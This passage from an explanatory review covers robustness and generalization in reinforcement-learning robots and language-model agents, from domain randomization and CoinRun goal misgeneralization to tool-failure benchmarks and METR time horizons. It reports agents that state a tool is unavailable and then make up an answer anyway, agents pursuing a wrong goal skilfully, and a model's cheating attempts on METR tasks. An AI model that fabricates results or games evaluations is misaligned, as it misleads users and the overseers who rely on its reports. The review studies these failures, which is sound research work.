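The contrast was even sharper for the vision system that located the cube. Without randomized images in training, its average error in estimating the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. Adding them raised the simulated error slightly, to 6.5°, but cut the real error to 7.8°, which was low enough to be usable.

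On the Rubik's Cube, software worked out the solution and the robot hand had to carry it out. Using a cube with built-in sensors, the best policy, which trained for months, completed half of a difficult sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. When cameras alone tracked the cube, those success rates fell to 20% and zero. The full sequence needs 43 successful moves, so even to complete it 20% of the time, each move must succeed about 96% of the time, if the moves are independent.

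The researchers also disturbed the hand in ways it had not trained for. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still make several moves in each condition. This is encouraging evidence of graceful degradation, but they didn't measure how much performance fell.

They did measure two other disturbances across 10,000 simulated trials. When they chose new random values for the physical properties in the middle of a run, or disabled a random joint, the chance of failure jumped and then declined as the run continued. With a disabled joint, performance never fully returned to normal. It also stayed worse than in runs where the joint was disabled from the start, perhaps because the policy's memory still held information from before the fault.

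The policy's memory seems to have made this adjustment possible. A small separate network could eventually predict from the policy's internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, although nobody had trained the policy to record this. Because no single way of moving worked in every simulated world, randomization may have trained the policy to infer during each run which world it was in, as well as placing reality inside the training range. This would make the early moves the riskiest, and the hand was indeed more likely to drop the cube near the beginning.

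A single average doesn't show this kind of recovery, so Wibowo and colleagues propose reporting the immediate drop in performance after a change separately from how quickly and how completely an agent recovers. They also cite Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark that disturbs different stages of an agent's interaction with its environment. All the RL methods evaluated on it showed substantial weaknesses.

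RoboTwin 2.0, a more recent simulated set of 50 two-armed robot tasks, can similarly randomize textures, lighting, clutter, table height and the wording of instructions. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) lists results for π0.5, a robot foundation model (a large pre-trained policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements). After training on tidy scenes alone, it succeeded in 70.7% of tidy scenes and 46.0% of randomized ones. After training on both kinds, it succeeded in 82.7% and 76.8%, so the share of its tidy-scene success rate that it kept in randomized scenes rose from 65% to 93%. The model learned from demonstrations, not by RL. Its improvement on tidy scenes suggests that the more varied data did more than prepare it for clutter.

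### The coin that moved

Randomization helps with the properties that someone chose to vary. CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, shows what can happen when a property stays constant.

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the original version, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, which is always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent this way and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

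This is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, even though the reward was correct throughout training. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned exactly the same reward, and further training on those levels could not have favoured one over the other.

More levels of the same kind don't solve the problem either. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels, whereas Procgen agents needed at most 10,000 to handle new levels well. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, so it may have collected most of these coins only because they were on its route. In one recorded case, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

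Modest variation in the coin's position during training made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent could then collect coins anywhere in a level. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that the failure became less common as training grew more varied. When the coin is sometimes short of the end, an agent that runs past it loses reward, so collecting the coin and running to the end no longer earn the same reward.

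*CoinRun* also describes a fix that doesn't require anyone to vary the coin's position in advance. Its agent kept learning in the changed levels without receiving any reward there, and it went back for the coin in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck. This fix requires access to the new conditions before a mistake matters.

Langosco and colleagues counted goal misgeneralization separately from failures of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. The distinction matters because skill can make a wrong aim more harmful. For example, a hospital robot might always have delivered medicine to the last ward on a corridor during training. If the destination later changes, a skilled robot would deliver the medicine to the wrong patients, whereas a clumsy one might stall halfway, where someone would find it.

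Let m be the probability that the robot pursues the wrong aim and s the probability that it achieves whichever aim it pursues. It completes the right task with probability (1 − m)s and the wrong one with probability ms. If m is 0.4 and training raises s from 0.5 to 0.95, correct deliveries rise from 30% to 57%, but wrong deliveries, the more dangerous failure, also rise from 20% to 38%. Only a lower m can reverse this, and more practice on the usual route does not lower m.

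### Mild changes and learned world models

A policy can also depend on a learned model of the world, which predicts what each action will do. A planner uses the model to compare possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. The simulation lemma bounds the damage from prediction errors only when the errors are small, so the guarantee depends on how easily a harmless change makes them large.

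In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested this with Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They trained several world models on the same expert data, then altered one feature of the scene at a time. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
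| Colour of the agent | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the block | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Size of the agent | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Size of the block | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Shape of the block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Changing the background colour cut the success rate of two of the models by almost nine tenths, although it has no effect on how a block slides. DINO-WM, which uses visual features from a model pre-trained on other images, did only slightly worse when the agent or the block changed colour, but its success rate was already low. The same three models score 94, 78 and 92% in the paper's standard Push-T test, so conditions here were presumably harder even before any change. PLDM did no worse when the agent changed shape but did badly after every other change.

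When Maes and colleagues added distracting squares to the picture, the models tolerated a few and then got worse rapidly rather than gradually. Prediction error was higher in less familiar conditions, but within each condition it was about the same for successful and failed runs, so an operator could not have relied on it to tell which runs would fail.

These tests used models trained on recorded data for planning, so they don't measure how an RL policy would have performed. They do show what can happen when appearance doesn't vary during training. Developers who use such a model as a simulator for RL risk passing its sensitivities on to the policy.

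### Demonstrations with and without perturbation

Liu and colleagues directly compared adding more data with adding more varied data. They trained π0.5 on a real robot to pick up a named object and put it in a named container. They argue that in ordinary demonstrations, an incidental cue often predicts the right action as well as the relevant evidence does. For example, the target fills the wrist camera's view because the operator is reaching for it, and the arm always lifts after the gripper closes. A policy can therefore learn to reach for whatever is near the camera, or to lift even when the gripper has closed on nothing. More demonstrations of the same kind don't remove these habits, just as training on more CoinRun levels didn't stop the agent from running to the end of each level.

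Their method, PerturBot, changes the training data in three ways. It adds distracting objects to the wrist camera's images without changing the correct action, adds the relevant details of each action to the instructions, and includes pieces of random and failed attempts labelled with what the robot actually did. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same numbers of demonstrations, across 50 test layouts. "Empty lifts" is the share of separate trials in which the robot lifted its arm after a failed grasp.

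| Demonstrations | Ordinary success | PerturBot success | Ordinary empty lifts | PerturBot empty lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 48% | 86% | 46% |
| 250 | 36% | 66% | 84% | 34% |
| 500 | 42% | 84% | 82% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 96% | 80% | 18% |

Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points with PerturBot and 6.0 without it. With 125 demonstrations, PerturBot matched ordinary training with 1,000. The columns for empty lifts are more relevant to graceful degradation. Ordinary training raised success by 18 points but reduced empty lifts by only 6, so a developer watching the success rate would have overestimated how much the robot's response to a failed grasp had improved.

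PerturBot also used recordings of random and failed movements in addition to the listed demonstrations. The content of this extra data evidently mattered more than its amount. In tests with 500 demonstrations, adding an equal duration of successful demonstrations instead left empty lifts at 80%, compared with 44% for the random and failed recordings.

A robot can also become robust to one disturbance by ignoring useful information. With the wrist camera removed, a distracting object diverted the robot in 12% of trials, down from 68% and lower than PerturBot's 20%. But overall success also fell, from 42% to 26%. Robustness tests should therefore include both changes the robot should respond to and changes it should ignore.

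The experiment covers one model and mostly one kind of task, and it used only imitation learning. With 50 layouts, the success rates at 500 demonstrations are uncertain by 10 to 14 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling a failed attempt can't create a recovery that nobody recorded. RL could in principle supply those recoveries, since the robot would try different actions after an empty grasp and earn a reward for the ones that worked. Neither PerturBot nor *stable-worldmodel* tests whether RL does this for a robot foundation model.

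### Which kind of "more" to choose

For a developer with a fixed training budget, the evidence favours varying features that have stayed constant so far. For example, moving the coin within a fifth of the level achieved what training on 100,000 levels with a fixed coin did not. Training for more steps in one environment builds necessary skill, but it can't correct an aim or a habit that earns full reward there. Adding environments prepares an agent for new arrangements of whatever already varies between them.

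Akkaya and colleagues found that policies trained from the start on wide, fixed ranges of variation learned more slowly than those whose ranges grew with their ability. They suspect that starting with wide ranges would make a hard enough task impossible to learn. Someone also has to notice that a feature is constant before varying it, which is difficult for features that everyone takes for granted.

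A developer can check how well training on varied conditions carries over to new ones by leaving one kind of variation out. For a warehouse robot, this might mean randomizing lighting, weights and shelf positions but keeping the floor dry, then measuring how performance falls as the floor gets more slippery. If performance falls slowly and the robot stops or slows down when it loses its grip, there is some reason to hope that it will cope with other conditions missing from training. If it keeps driving at full speed towards the usual shelf, the developer has to add floor friction to the training and hold out a different feature for the next test.

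## How much reinforcement learning helps language-model agents

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how far a language-model agent's robustness carries over to a kind of problem left out of its training. They used RL to train a model on misspelt requests, confusing lists of tools and misleading tool descriptions, then tested it on tools that failed while running. It handled these failures better than the same model after ordinary RL, but only slightly better than the model before either kind of RL training.

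### What AgentRobustBench changes

The benchmark contains 199 short tasks from five existing test sets. In each task, a model receives a request and a list of tools, and has to call the right tool with the right arguments. Zhou and colleagues altered the tasks in 22 ways, most based on faults that developers had reported in public software repositories. They tested 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini.

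| What changes | Types | Example | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text the model reads | 4 | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 points |
| The tools on offer | 6 | A second tool with the same name and the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| The information for choosing between tools | 6 | A tool with "Budget" in its name but a higher listed cost | About 40 points |
| What happens after a call | 6 | A timeout | About 30 points |

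Even the changes averaged within one row differed in their effects. Typing errors alone lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, while rewording a tool's description made almost no difference.

The 40-point fall may partly reflect unclear tasks. Models did worst, with accuracy between 4% and 22%, when the correct tool had an abbreviated name and a similar tool had the full name. In the published example, the user asks about a gene mutation without saying they prefer a cheap or quick tool, so a person might well choose the tool with the full name too. The tool failures provide a cleaner comparison, although their scoring also needs care.

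### Larger models under tool failures

The testing software intercepts the model's first tool call and returns an error message instead of a result. The error is one of six types: a timeout, too many requests, invalid or expired credentials, a server error, an unreadable response, or a response in the wrong format. The model then has one more turn, and scores 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong call or no call.

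The table shows the results for Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Accuracy with failures is the average over all six messages.

| Parameters | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with failures | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 67.3% | 38.0% | 56% |
| 14 billion | 74.9% | 49.8% | 67% |
| 32 billion | 75.4% | 37.7% | 50% |

The largest model is the most accurate under normal conditions but has the lowest retention. Each average with failures comes from 1,194 results on only 199 tasks, so its 95% margin of error is about 3 points if the results on a task are independent and about 7 if they are always the same. The 14-billion-parameter model's 12-point lead is probably real. The results show no sign that the 32-billion-parameter model handles failures better than the 8-billion-parameter model.

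The averages also combine very different responses. The smallest of the three models kept nearly all its accuracy after a timeout, at 66.8%, but scored 3.5% after a message about credentials. The low score may partly reflect sensible behaviour, because a model that stops and explains the problem to the user gets no credit. Expired credentials have to be replaced, and an agent that has sent too many requests should usually wait. Without the messages about credentials and too many requests, the three models score 51%, 59% and 47%, so accuracy still does not improve steadily with size.

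### One small model trained in different ways

The clearest evidence about RL comes from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an older model with 3 billion parameters, because Zhou and colleagues could compare several versions of it. The RL versions used GRPO, a common method that has the model answer each task several times and compares the answers with each other. If answer i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

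Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Here the model wrote four answers per task, and each could earn up to 1 point for its format and 3 for the correct tool and parameters. If the four rewards were 4, 4, 1 and 1, the mean would be 2.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, so the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1.

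The RL runs used the same code, settings and starting model, with about 4,000 tasks each, and differed only in how many of those tasks contained alterations. The alterations covered the 16 types that change text or tool lists, but none of the six failures. The supervised version was trained to reproduce correct tool calls rather than rewarded for making them.

| Further training | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with failures | Retention |
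|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% | 61% |
| Supervised, clean tasks | 59.8% | 2.1% | 3% |
| RL, clean tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% | 51% |
| RL, half the tasks altered | 65.8% | 42.6% | 65% |
| RL, all tasks altered | 64.3% | 41.2% | 64% |

Under normal conditions the five versions score within 6 points of each other, so an ordinary benchmark would not show that one of them is almost useless after an error message.

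Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained by RL on altered tasks scored 9 points higher with failures than one trained by RL on clean tasks (p < 0.001). They describe this as closing about 27% of the gap between normal accuracy and accuracy with failures, but that percentage is relative to the model trained on clean tasks. Failures lowered that model's accuracy by 31.5 points, compared with 23.1 for the model trained on altered tasks and 23.7 for the model with no further training. The altered tasks may therefore have done more to keep RL from damaging an existing ability than to teach a new one. The model trained on altered tasks led the one with no further training by 4 points, which is within the margin of error.

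RL on clean tasks, which left out failures, appeared to lower accuracy with failures by about 5 points. That drop is also too small to be certain, but two other small models moved in the same direction. The same training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's normal accuracy from 57% to 70%, while its accuracy with failures fell from 37% to 33%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's normal accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, while its accuracy with failures went from 34% to 33%.

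Other RL methods gave more favourable results. MUA-RL, which trains an agent in longer conversations with simulated users, scored 45% with failures at 8 billion parameters and 47% at 32 billion, compared with 38% for Qwen3 at both sizes. But at 14 billion, it scored 43%, below Qwen3's 50%. Practice over several turns may teach a model to respond to what a tool returns, but these comparisons don't show whether that caused the higher scores.

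Supervised training did by far the worst. Neither it nor RL on clean tasks included tool failures, so practice with errors can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that RL changes a model less, because it adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives. Most of the 32% would then come from behavior the model already had before RL.

All the margins of error reflect the limited number of test tasks. Each version in the table comes from a single checkpoint, so the margins don't include variation between training runs. The experiments with different random seeds showed that this variation can be large under changed conditions.

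### Persistence as an explanation

Zhou and colleagues think that training on altered tasks made the model more persistent. They base this on a count of its mistakes over the 1,194 attempts in which tools failed.

| Result of the second turn | RL on clean tasks | RL on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | about 462 |
| No call | 380 | about 240 |

When the model made no call, it often told the user that the tool had failed and suggested trying later. After training on altered tasks, it did this in about 140 fewer cases. The net result was 106 more correct calls and 34 more wrong ones.

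The counts fit the explanation but don't prove it. Nothing in the training rewarded a second attempt, and nobody varied the model's persistence separately to see whether its accuracy changed too. It is also unclear why practice with misleading tool names would make a model retry after a timeout.

A deployed agent shouldn't always keep trying when a tool fails. A wrong call to a booking service might cancel someone else's ticket, whereas reporting that the service is down only delays the user. An agent also can't tell from a timeout whether its call took effect, so repeating even a correct call might buy a second ticket, and AgentRobustBench would count that repeat as a success.

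Zhou and colleagues measured transfer directly in another experiment. They trained a model on altered text and altered tool lists, but without misleading information about cost and speed. On tasks with misleading information, its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after RL on clean tasks. Training on a set of the same size that included misleading information raised accuracy to 30.3%. Training only on the other kinds of alteration therefore gave roughly a third of the improvement.

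### Why the Princeton audit found near-perfect robustness

In the Princeton audit, most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed. These results differ from AgentRobustBench's partly because the audit tested models from leading companies, while most of the models in AgentRobustBench are small. But o4-mini, a commercial model in AgentRobustBench, kept 61% of its accuracy, falling from 70.9% to 43.2%.

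How the test was scored explains more of o4-mini's loss. The model scored 7.0% after the "too many requests" error and 9.5% after the message about credentials, the two cases where another immediate call is hardest to justify. It averaged 60.7% on the other four failures, a retention of 86%. An agent in the Princeton tests could also take several more turns to recover, and was scored on whether it eventually completed the task.

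The rate of failure matters as well. AgentRobustBench puts a failure in every task. In the Princeton audit, if the published code matches the experiments, retries in the surrounding software left only about 2% of calls with a visible failure. Suppose a task takes five calls. About 90% of runs would then contain no visible failure, and an agent with 61% retention in the other 10% would have an overall retention of

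0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.61 ≈ 0.96

The same agent could therefore look fragile in one test and almost perfectly robust in the other. The Princeton figure is closer to what an operator would see with reliable tools and automatic retries, while AgentRobustBench is more informative about an outage of a service that every task depends on.

### Moving to an unseen environment

When a tool fails, the task and the other tools stay the same. Moving an agent into an environment with different knowledge, observations and actions is a harder test. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five simulated environments at a time: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), making Minecraft items (TextCraft), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

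Within an environment, training on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones. The team classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the original 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at them. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached after training on hard tasks. The gain was much smaller on SearchQA, where training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4% to 21.1%.

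Across environments, the benefit nearly disappeared. The table gives the changes for the 7-billion-parameter model in percentage points.

| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.7 | −2.4 (ALFWorld) |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 (ALFWorld) |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 (SearchQA) |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
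| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 (WebShop) |

Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the score by an average of 3.4 points in unseen environments, compared with 41.5 in the training environment. The smaller model gained 3.3 points in unseen environments, so doubling the size made no visible difference. In 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unseen environment, RL lowered the score.

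Xi and colleagues think the worst fall, on WebShop, happened because the agent had come to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop does not. This is plausible, but the 3-billion-parameter model had the same list in training, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after BabyAI training, so a developer couldn't have predicted the direction of the change from the environment alone.

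Some skills transferred for understandable reasons. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, but after training on SearchQA, it picked out the key details first. This training raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. However, an agent trained on ALFWorld failed on a search question because it kept sending almost the same query.

Further training in the new environment can close the gap. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly above an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training in all five environments one after another did about as well as mixing them, though the agents forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA. Further training is therefore useful to developers who know which environment their agent will face, but it offers little protection in environments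 that haven't been built yet.

### Which training environments help

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked which environments a developer should train an agent in without knowing where it will be used. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a laboratory simulator) or Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

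The table shows results for a version that was first trained on examples from every environment except Sokoban. "Text per state" is the average number of characters that describe the current situation. The average number of steps per attempt, counting each failure as 50 steps, indicates how much planning a task takes. All changes are in percentage points.

| Training environment | Text per state | Steps per attempt | Change there | Average change in the other three |
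|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |

RL lowered every score outside the training environment. The losses were smallest after training on Sokoban and SciWorld, which combine long descriptions with long plans. Realism seemed to matter much less, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, lowered scores less than training on a simulated household. With only four environments, many other differences between them could explain this ranking, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

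They then tested one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant text to half of the training runs. For example, a household scene might mention the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. This is a form of domain randomization, similar to the distracting objects that PerturBot added to a robot's camera images. Across two versions of the model and three training environments, the added text improved 11 of the 15 scores in other environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. The average improvement was 2.8 points, but 14 of the 15 scores were still below their level before RL.

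The initial supervised examples also preserved performance only in the environments they covered, which included WebShop but not Sokoban. After RL on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 34.0% for the version trained on these examples and from 34.4% to 15.0% for the version without them. After RL on WebShop, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for the version with the examples and stayed at about 13% for the other. Broad preparation can therefore hide a weakness from a developer who tests only the covered environments.

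Differences in the models' prior training may explain why Xi and colleagues found a small average gain while the average here fell slightly. Xi and colleagues began with models that had no agent training, so RL in any environment could teach general skills such as acting in the required format. The Llama model had already had some agent training before the main experiments, which would leave it less to learn and more to forget. The studies also used different model families. Neither result suggests that RL in one environment makes an agent broadly good at unfamiliar ones.

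### Recognising a failure and answering anyway

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised training with RL and included tasks that had become impossible, which none of the scores so far cover. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples in a sandbox of map queries and calculations until both versions did almost perfectly under familiar conditions. They then changed the requests, tools and feedback on 880 test examples.

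The RL agent usually performed better than the supervised agent. In one test, a familiar tool kept its name, but its description was changed to forbid its use. The supervised agent often called it anyway, and the RL agent did so less often. When a call returned a message that the tool was obsolete, along with the name of a replacement, the RL agent generally switched, while the supervised agent tended to treat the message as a successful result. The RL agent was also better at applying a changed rule, such as a calculation tool that now multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

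Both did badly when the order of two tools was reversed, so that the tool that used to come first now needed the other's output. The documentation explained the new order, but the agents often kept using the old one, much as the language models ignored an explicit swap of two function names.

The most worrying result came when a necessary tool failed permanently and there was no alternative. Both agents rarely declined to answer. The supervised agent typically ignored the error, while the RL agent often noted that the tool seemed to be unavailable and then made up an answer anyway. An operator could spot the problem by reading the transcript, but it would be hidden from a user who sees only the answer.

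Lv and colleagues trace this to the reward, which assumed that every task had a solution. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If a guess has probability q of being correct, it earns q on average, while declining earns nothing. Guessing is then never worse, however small q is. If a wrong answer instead costs c, guessing pays only when

q − c(1 − q) > 0, which means q > c/(1 + c)

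With c = 3, an agent would get a higher expected reward by declining whenever its chance of being right was below 75%. More training with the original reward can't teach this, because under that reward declining is never better than answering.

Examples of dead ends did teach agents to decline impossible tasks, at least under supervised training. The untrained model declined in 12.2% of the impossible cases, and the supervised agent in 0.2%. When Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the training examples to add recoveries, dead ends and renamed tools, the supervised agent's rate rose to 99.6%. Adding only recoveries almost eliminated the loss of accuracy when a tool's output gave the name of its replacement, but the agent still declined in just 1.7% of impossible cases. Adding only dead ends raised that figure to 99.2% but left the agent poor at switching to the replacement tool.

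Agents therefore learned to recover from failures and to stop as separate skills. AgentRobustBench measures only recovery, because every failure in it has a correct next call. A developer who trains an agent to persist should test it on a mix of temporary and permanent failures, and record how often it gives up too soon and how often it invents a result.

### What continued training adds

GRPO itself limits how much a model can learn from tasks it has mastered. If every answer to a task earns the same reward, each one equals the mean and has an advantage of zero. With a reward of 0 or 1 and N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance that a task provides any signal is

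1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

Xi and colleagues used eight attempts per task. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, more than 99% of such tasks provide a training signal. That share falls to about 34% when the chance is 95%, and to about 8% when it is 99%. Tasks that the model almost never solves are equally uninformative. Training therefore yields less when tasks are very easy or very hard for the model, which may help explain why Xi and colleagues often got their best results by training on easy tasks before hard ones.

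Doubling the Sokoban training from 150 to 300 steps roughly doubled the improvement on Sokoban, from 36 to 68 points. When Liu and colleagues ranked training environments by how well agents then performed in other environments, the longer Sokoban run did slightly worse than the shorter one but still better than training on WebShop or ALFWorld. The loss in other environments was thus not proportionate to the gain on Sokoban.

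Lv and colleagues report that both of their agents became less robust as training continued and explored less when feedback was unclear. For the supervised agent, most of the damage on the hardest tests came early. When a familiar tool's description forbade its use, accuracy was 68 points below normal after 200 steps and still 50 points below after 800. To catch such a loss, a developer needs to test from the beginning of training, not just compare the last few checkpoints.

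RL can also reduce the variety of a model's attempts, as Xi and colleagues note from earlier research on reasoning. This makes retrying less useful. If an agent has a 50% chance of success and makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If it makes the same attempt three times, like the agent that kept repeating its search query, the chance stays at 50%.

Finishing tasks in fewer turns has a similar drawback. After RL on easy BabyAI tasks, the smaller model took 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8, which saves time when its first approach is right. But when Xi and colleagues used another language model to classify the agents' failures, more than 10% in every environment involved confirmation bias, where an agent reached a conclusion and did not check it.

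## Testing long tasks, where errors accumulate

An agent that doesn't check its conclusions can carry an early mistake through the rest of a task. A model can therefore look robust at every step and still fail most long tasks.

### Accuracy and recovery

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task. It completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose it notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 90%. With an error rate e, a recovery rate r and n steps,

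P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% with no recovery would give the same 90%, so recovery matters as much as accuracy. The formula doesn't account for the extra steps a repair takes, which can also go wrong, or for errors that can't be repaired. For example, an agent may be unable to recall a payment it has already sent.

As with all-or-nothing scoring, a small drop in accuracy per step can become a large drop in success over the whole task. If an unfamiliar file format lowers accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99%, the success rate over 100 steps falls from 90% to 37%.

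### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this idea to data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and that agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

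The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard is roughly constant for each minute of human time. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and t the length of the task, then

P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

If an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord took this model's good fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

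Comparing the 80% and 50% horizons is a simple way to check whether the hazard is constant, because a constant hazard would make the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, found that it was four to six times shorter. The table adds figures for individual models. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and predate METR's current set of tasks. The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

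| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |

The largest estimates are very uncertain. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, even after METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is within that limit, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

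GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depends on how the evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these figures robust.

### Whether the hazard changes during a task

All three ratios in the table are above 3.1, which suggests that success falls more slowly with length than a constant hazard predicts. Hamilton (2026) asked whether the hazard stays constant or decreases as tasks get longer, and fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

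P(success) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower κ gives a hazard that falls as the task goes on. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports estimates of κ that clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were significantly below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant hazard. For people, κ was about 0.37. The table shows how much κ matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

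| Prediction | Constant hazard | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

Neither prediction for the 99% horizon deserves much trust. METR's type of curve fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull, yet Ord notes that it predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, which is largely right for an operator who needs 99%.

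A falling curve of this shape also doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard one with probability 0.1. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and on (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%, of two-hour tasks. If it had a 50% chance of failing in every hour of every task, it would succeed on only 25% of two-hour tasks. The success rate therefore falls more slowly than it would if all tasks were equally hard, even though the agent's chance of failing stays constant within each task.

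Tasks of similar length differ in how reliably an agent completes them. METR reports that, among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, six independent runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks.

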